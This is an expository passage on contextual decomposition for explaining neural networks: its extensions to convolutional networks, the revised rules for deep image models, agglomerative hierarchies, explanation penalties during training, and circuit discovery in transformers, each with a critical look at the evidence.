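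This resembles the earlier finding that "doctor" counts as male while "nurse" does not count as female. It is evidence that those translation models have a masculine default, but not that intercepts cause it. Manna and colleagues also examined how strongly the models' attention linked occupations to pronouns, but caution that attention weights do not establish a cause. They recommend swapping internal activations between runs of a model instead. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports interventions on both verb number and pronoun gender in several languages, with a control in which the target words are arbitrary.

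## Extending the method to convolutional networks

Most of CD's difficult choices in an LSTM concern the products of gates and states. A convolutional network has no gates and consists mainly of weighted sums and simple activation functions, so CD needs only a few rules, and the effect of each is easier to see. Two groups extended CD to these networks in 2018. They started from nearly the same rules, but one group replaced two of its rules after poor results on image networks.

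### Filters, ReLU and max-pooling

A convolutional network reads text with many small pattern detectors called filters. A filter of width $n$ covers $n$ neighbouring characters and moves along the word one position at a time. With weight vectors $W_0, \dots, W_{n-1}$, an intercept $b$ and character embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_T$, its output at position $t$ is

$$z_t = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} W_i\cdot x_{t+i} + b$$

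Training might turn a filter of width 2 into a detector for the letters "as". ReLU then replaces negative outputs with zero, so $c_t = \max(0, z_t)$. Max-pooling keeps only the highest value in the word, $c = \max_t c_t$, which reflects how strongly the filter matches at its best position, wherever that is. A final linear layer turns the pooled values of all the filters into one logit per class.

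Image networks do the same in two dimensions. A filter covers a small square of the image, pooling usually covers a small neighbourhood, and the network stacks many such layers.

### Splitting a filter's output

Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, studied networks that predict grammatical properties of a word from its letters. Their network has 525 filters, with widths from 1 to 6. Let $S$ be the set of positions in focus, which need not be next to one another. A filter's output is a sum over positions, so it splits without any approximation:

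$$\beta_t = \sum_{t+i\,\in\,S} W_i\cdot x_{t+i}, \qquad \gamma_t = \sum_{t+i\,\notin\,S} W_i\cdot x_{t+i}, \qquad z_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t + b$$

For ReLU, Godin and colleagues use the same average as for the LSTM's tanh, taken over the orders in which the inside term, the outside term and the intercept can be added. They then add the intercept's share to the outside part.

For max-pooling, the method selects the position with the highest total $c_t$ and carries forward its inside and outside parts. Taking the maximum of each part separately would not preserve the total. Suppose one position has an inside part of 3 and an outside part of −2, and another has 0 and 2. The totals are 1 and 2, so the pooling layer outputs 2, and the method carries forward 0 and 2. The separate maxima, 3 and 2, would add up to 5.

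This rule credits only the position where a filter's activation is highest. If a filter reaches 3.0 at one end of a long word and 2.9 at the other, the 2.9 gets no credit, even though blanking out the 3.0 position would lower the filter's maximum by only 0.1. CD and leave-one-out can therefore give very different scores to a word that contains the same pattern twice.

The score for class $j$ is $W_j\cdot\beta$, as in the LSTM. With a single convolutional layer there are no cross-terms to sort, and letters can interact only through ReLU and pooling.

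### A planted character

To check the rules, Godin and colleagues trained the network to tell singular from plural Spanish words and added an artificial character to the beginning of some of them. A singular word received the character with probability $p$ and a plural word with probability $1-p$. At $p = 1$, the presence or absence of the character determines the label, and at $p = 0.5$ it carries no information about the label.

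They then added the character to every singular test word and counted how often it had the highest CD score of all the characters. At $p = 1$ it always did. As they lowered $p$, the real singular ending had the highest score more often, and at $p = 0.5$ the artificial character no longer mattered. These results are averages over five training runs.

At $p = 1$ the correct answer is known, and CD gave it. Between the two extremes, nobody knows how much the network relied on the character, so only the direction of the change is informative. The test is also easy, because a single character carries the cue. When Bastings and colleagues planted a single decisive token in an LSTM's training data, even gradient times input always identified it. Godin and colleagues did not compare CD with any other method.

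### Do the scores match the linguists' segments?

The main experiment used Finnish, Spanish and Swedish words. For about 300 words per language, Silfverberg and Hulden had marked which letters express which property. In the Spanish adjective "económicas", for instance, the "a" marks the feminine and the "s" the plural. This gave 278 word-property pairs for Finnish, 340 for Spanish and 137 for Swedish.

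Godin and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a bidirectional LSTM of similar size for each language. The networks saw each word alone, without its sentence and without any information about segments. Their accuracies, averaged over all the properties, were nearly the same:

| | Finnish | Spanish | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common value | 82.20% | 72.39% | 69.79% |
| Convolutional network | 94.81% | 88.93% | 90.09% |
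| Bidirectional LSTM | 95.13% | 89.33% | 89.45% |

When the linguists had marked two letters, Godin and colleagues scored every pair of letters in the word and checked whether the marked pair ranked near the top. Among pairs (or longer runs) of consecutive letters, the marked segment was in the top two in 76% to 93% of cases, depending on the language and the network. When they also included non-consecutive letters, the figure was above 67% for Spanish and Swedish and above 50% for Finnish.

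These figures are well above chance. In an eight-letter word, two random guesses would find a one-letter segment 25% of the time and a two-letter segment 29% of the time, or 7% if the two letters need not be consecutive.

The linguists' segments still have the same limitation as the human sentiment labels, because a network may use different letters from the ones a linguist would mark. Godin and colleagues therefore counted which characters most often had the highest score for one property in each language. The table shows the two most frequent patterns, with the percentage of correctly classified words in which each scored highest. An underscore stands for any character.

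| Property | Network | Single characters | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish past tense | Convolutional | i (71%), t (8%) | ui (12%), si (11%) |
| | LSTM | i (69%), t (22%) | ti (13%), t_i (12%) |
| Spanish feminine | Convolutional | a (77%), ó (14%) | a + end of word (34%), as (20%) |
| | LSTM | a (69%), i (16%) | as (23%), a + end of word (13%) |
| Swedish plural | Convolutional | n (21%), a (18%) | rn (8%), na (5%) |
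| | LSTM | n (25%), r (19%) | na (13%), a_r (4%) |

Many of these patterns make sense. Finnish forms the past tense with "i" or "si". Spanish feminine words often end in "a", but many end in "ión", which fits the "ó". In Swedish, the ending "na" appears only after one of the plural suffixes "or", "ar" and "er", so a network can correctly rely on it as a sign of the plural, even though linguists assign the plural to those suffixes.

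Other disagreements are harder to judge. For the Swedish plural "kronor", CD ranked "o" and "r" highest in the convolutional network, which matches the suffix, but "k" and "r" highest in the LSTM. The LSTM may depend on a letter from the stem, but the difference could also come from the decomposition rules, since CD has to divide gates and sort cross-terms in the LSTM but not in the convolutional network. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

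### Why the network doesn't call "gusta" feminine

In Spanish, a final "a" is strong evidence that a word is feminine, but many words that end in "a" are not. The verb form "gusta" ("likes"), for example, has no gender, and the convolutional network classified it correctly. According to CD, the final "a" counted towards "feminine", but the stem "gust" counted against it by enough to change the outcome.

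To see whether this is typical, Godin and colleagues collected all the test words that end in "a" but are not feminine. The network wrongly classified 44 of them as feminine and correctly classified 199 as not feminine. For each word, they found the sets of characters with the highest and lowest scores for "feminine". They then compared the two groups of words with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether one group's values tend to rank higher than another's.

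The highest scores did not differ between the two groups ($p = 1.000$). The difference in the lowest scores had $p = 0.070$, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Godin and colleagues call this borderline and conclude that the network's prediction depends on finding enough negative evidence to outweigh the "a". The data suggest this but don't establish it. With only 44 words in the smaller group, the test could have missed a real difference.

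The comparison also leaves out the scores for the other classes. The softmax compares logits, so the network can reject "feminine" either because the evidence against it is strong or because another class has more evidence in its favour. Only scores for all the classes could show which happened.

### New rules for deep image networks

Singh and colleagues independently arrived at nearly the same rules as Godin and colleagues. They found that these rules performed poorly on deep networks for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they changed how CD treats intercepts and ReLU. Their rule for max-pooling still keeps the contributions from the position with the largest activation.

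Instead of putting the intercept in the outside part, they divide it in proportion to the absolute sizes of the two terms. In a layer with weights $W$, the inside term is $u = W\beta_{i-1}$ and the outside term is $v = W\gamma_{i-1}$. The new inside part is

$$\beta_i = u + b\,\frac{|u|}{|u| + |v|}$$

The outside part gets the rest of the intercept. If the inside term is 2, the outside term is −1, and the intercept is 0.6, the inside part becomes 2.4 and the outside part becomes −0.8.

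For ReLU, they drop the average over orders. The new inside part is ReLU applied to the old inside part alone, and the outside part is the remainder:

$$\beta_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}), \qquad \gamma_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1} + \gamma_{i-1}) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1})$$

Both rules preserve the total, but they divide it differently:

| Inside input | Outside input | Output of ReLU | Averaging: inside, outside | Inside alone: inside, outside |
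|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | −0.5, 1.5 | 0, 1 |
| −3 | 2 | 0 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The top two rows describe the same unit with the focus swapped. Averaging gives the inputs 1.5 and −0.5 whichever one is in focus, and these add up to the output of 1. The new rule gives them 2 and 0 when each is in focus, which add up to 2. The scores of two patches that together cover an image therefore need not add up to the logit, even in a network with a single ReLU.

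In the bottom row, the part in focus switches the unit off. Averaging scores this as −1, and the new rule scores it as zero. An image patch can still get a negative score under the new rule if it activates a unit that has a negative weight in the next layer. But if the patch suppresses a unit that would have supported the class, its own score no longer reflects that.

In return, the context no longer affects the inside part at a ReLU. The context still has some influence, because the division of the intercept depends on the outside part and the winning position in max-pooling depends on the whole image. Jin and colleagues say that this version, too, fails their requirement of context independence because of the intercept rule. In a network without intercepts or max-pooling, the new rules would give exactly the network's output for the patch with the rest of the image set to zero. Singh and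 colleagues report that CD and this zeroing method give similar results in the early layers but diverge in later ones.

This similarity probably explains why the new rules suit deep networks. The inside part passes through each ReLU as an ordinary activation would, so its values tend to stay in the same range. With the older rules, Singh and colleagues saw extremely large scores in parts of an image that should not have mattered. The new ReLU rule removed these, and dividing the intercepts made the heat maps less noisy.

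They support the change only with heat maps for a few photographs, which they judged by eye. The changes made little difference on their smaller networks for SST and for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

Jin and colleagues nevertheless found that this version did much worse than the original CD on LSTMs. On the TACRED relation data, its word scores had a correlation of 0.03 with a linear model's coefficients, compared with 0.65 for CD. This may be because they used the ReLU rule on gates it was not designed for. They write that the method applies every activation function to the inside part alone, which for a sigmoid gate would give a phrase with no input a share of $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. Singh and colleagues state the rule only for ReLU, and a later review, Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, refers readers to the 2018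 formulas for sigmoid and tanh.

### A hierarchy of phrases and patches

The original CD leaves the choice of phrase to the analyst. Singh and colleagues automated it with agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which builds groups from the bottom up:

1. Score every word, or every small patch of an image, with CD.
2. Select the highest-scoring group and all groups whose scores are close to it.
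3. Extend each selected group by one neighbouring word or patch, and rank the extended groups by how much the extension raised the score.
4. Repeat until the groups cover the whole sentence or, for images, for a fixed number of rounds, and then merge the remaining groups.

The ranking in step 3 subtracts the old group's score but not the added word's score, so it differs from the interaction score used for negation. A strongly positive word can therefore join a phrase because of its own score, even if the two don't interact.

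The resulting tree can show where a prediction goes wrong. In one review, the LSTM reasonably scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a later phrase, about the cast failing to lift the film out of the ordinary, as negative. The score became wrongly positive only when the two phrases merged, so Singh and colleagues suspect that the LSTM had learned a mistaken interaction between them. In a photograph labelled "puck", the image network relied on a hockey player's skates as well as the puck. The score for "puck" rose clearly above those of the other leading classes only when the patches containing the skates and the puck merged.

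They tested whether such trees help people with eleven graduate students at their university, all of whom had taken a machine learning class. Each student saw explanations from two networks and had to pick the more accurate network. The worse network was a copy of the better one with some of its weights shuffled, which lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8% on SST and from 42.8% to 32.3% on ImageNet. The students compared networks three times for each combination of dataset and explanation method.

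On SST, students did better than guessing only with ACD and plain CD. ACD was significantly better than integrated gradients and leave-one-out, but not significantly better than plain CD. On ImageNet, only ACD beat guessing, but its advantage over the other methods was not significant, with $p$ between 0.07 and 0.15. On MNIST, all the methods did about equally well. So the study supports CD's scores for sentiment more clearly than ACD's hierarchy.

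The students also ranked the explanations by how much they increased their trust in the better network. ACD ranked significantly higher than every other method, including plain CD, on both SST and ImageNet. On SST, the students preferred the hierarchy even though it had not clearly helped them find the better network. All of these results are tentative because the study had only eleven participants and three examples per condition.

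Singh and colleagues also altered MNIST images slightly so that the network misclassified them, then compared the order in which pixels joined the hierarchy before and after. The rank correlations were between 0.59 and 0.76 across five kinds of attack. When they built the hierarchy with leave-one-out scores instead of CD, the correlations were 0.13 to 0.26. They conclude that the hierarchy captures fundamental features of an image. But the attacks changed the network's prediction, and an explanation that changes little may miss what caused that change.

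### Penalising unwanted explanations

In the work described so far, researchers used CD to study networks after training. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used it during training. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), adds a penalty to the training objective whenever the CD score of a chosen group of inputs differs from a target:

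$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{S}\big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - \text{target}_{i,S}\big\rVert_1$$

The first sum runs over the training examples, the second over the chosen groups in each example, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A target of zero trains the network to ignore the group.

CD suits this purpose because its scores come from a forward pass, so ordinary training can minimise them. Penalising a score based on gradients requires the gradient of a gradient, which takes more memory and computation. If a network's early layers stay fixed, CDEP also needs no gradients for them.

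The most practical test used photographs of skin lesions. About half of the images of harmless lesions contained colourful patches, such as plasters, while none of the images of cancers did. A network can therefore learn that a patch means "harmless". Rieger and colleagues located the patches automatically and set the target for their contribution to zero. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only when a network finds most of the cancers and raises few false alarms.

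| Training | F1, all test images | F1, images without patches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without the images that contain patches | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| CDEP | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Penalty on gradients | 0.44 | 0.46 |

CDEP did best, but leaving out the affected images achieved about half the improvement. The gradient penalty was at a disadvantage because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to train with smaller batches when using it.

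The effect was larger with artificial cues. In one version of MNIST, each digit had its own colour in the training images, and the colours were inverted in the test images. An ordinary network got 0.2% of the test images right. Rieger and colleagues penalised the scores of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape, and accuracy rose to 31.0%. Two gradient-based penalties reached 0.2% and 10.0%, and guessing would give 10%. In another version, where the misleading cue was a grey patch in a corner, all three penalties worked about equally well.

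They also trained LSTMs on SST sentences with planted cues to the label, then tested them on sentences where the cues no longer indicated it. CDEP raised accuracy from 56.6% to 75.4% when the cue was an unrelated word, and from 64.2% to 78.0% when it was "he" or "she".

These experiments test whether CD scores reflect how a network uses an input, which heat maps cannot show. If the scores were unrelated to this, lowering them would not make the network less dependent on the input. The improvements on test data without the cue show that it did. But the accuracy of 31.0% on the coloured digits is far below the 97.7% that Singh and colleagues' network reached on ordinary MNIST, so a network's CD scores for a cue can fall while the network continues to rely on it. The cues were also mostly single words, pixels or patches, so the results provide little evidence about how well CD handles interactions.

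### Finding circuits in transformers

The most active work on CD now concerns transformers. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced a version called CD-T in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*. Researchers can use it to look for circuits, small sets of model components that carry out a particular task.

The components in question are attention heads. At each position in a text, a head compares a vector called the query with a key vector from each position it can draw on. A softmax turns the results into weights, and the head outputs the weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values. Hsu and colleagues define the inside part of the output as

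$$\beta_z = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\beta_{\text{key}}^{\top}\beta_{\text{query}}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\beta_{\text{value}}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. Everything else goes to the outside part. As in the 2018 rule for LSTMs, products that mix inside and outside parts count as outside. Linear layers use the proportional division of intercepts from Singh and colleagues.

The softmax raises the same problem as the constant in a sigmoid. If the inside parts of the query and the keys are all zero, the softmax still gives every position an equal positive weight. A part that has no effect on the attention weights can therefore still pass on some of its values.

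Hsu and colleagues score attention heads, whereas the original CD scores phrases. They define the inside part as the head's activation on the current text minus its average activation over a set of texts, and the outside part as that average. They carry both parts forward to the model's output and pick the heads that contribute most to it. They then pick the earlier heads that contribute most to those, continue backward in this way, and remove any heads that turn out to be unnecessary.

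CD-T was tested on three tasks for which other researchers had already worked out circuits by hand. In one, the model must name the person who receives something in a sentence with two names. On average, CD-T ranked a head from the manual circuit above a head from outside it in 97% of comparisons. CD-T took seconds, whereas ACDC, an established method that removes connections one by one, often took hours. CD-T also needed fewer heads than a faster method based on gradients to match the full model's performance. The manual circuits still outperformed CD-T's circuits of the same size.

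In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) later ran their own implementation of CD-T and five other methods on the task with two names, using the language model GPT-2 Small. CD-T was the fastest, at 25 seconds, and its circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two measures of how well it accounts for the model's behaviour. But its top 15 components included none of the 15 attention heads in the manual circuit. Twelve of the 15 were feed-forward layers, which Hsu and colleagues had left out of their search.

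The two results are compatible, because a method can rank attention heads correctly and still place feed-forward layers above all of them. Together, they show that the agreement with manual circuits depends on searching only among heads. Seth and colleagues used a single random seed and don't present their comparison as a general ranking of the methods.

CD-T can work without the pairs of contrasting prompts that most methods of this kind require, which is part of its appeal. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, list contextual decomposition among the recent approaches with this advantage. Hsu and colleagues still took their average activations from specially constructed texts, for example with the names swapped. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, averaged over ordinary texts instead, with equal numbers from each class. They also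 replaced the original relevance score, which measures only the size of a head's contribution, with one that is positive when the head supports the correct answer and negative when it opposes it.

They applied this version to sentiment classification in Indonesian with Llama-3.2-1B and found circuits of about 63 of the model's 512 attention heads. Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages lowered accuracy by 52.8%, compared with 14.1% for the same number of random heads outside the circuit. This test intervenes on the model, so its result doesn't depend on how CD assigns contributions.

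Nur'aini and colleagues then adapted the model to four related languages by training almost only the heads in the circuit. The model learned the new languages about as well as with other methods, and retained its Indonesian more consistently than with any of them. But training random heads outside the circuit sometimes worked just as well for the new language, so a model can also learn a task with heads that had little to do with it before.
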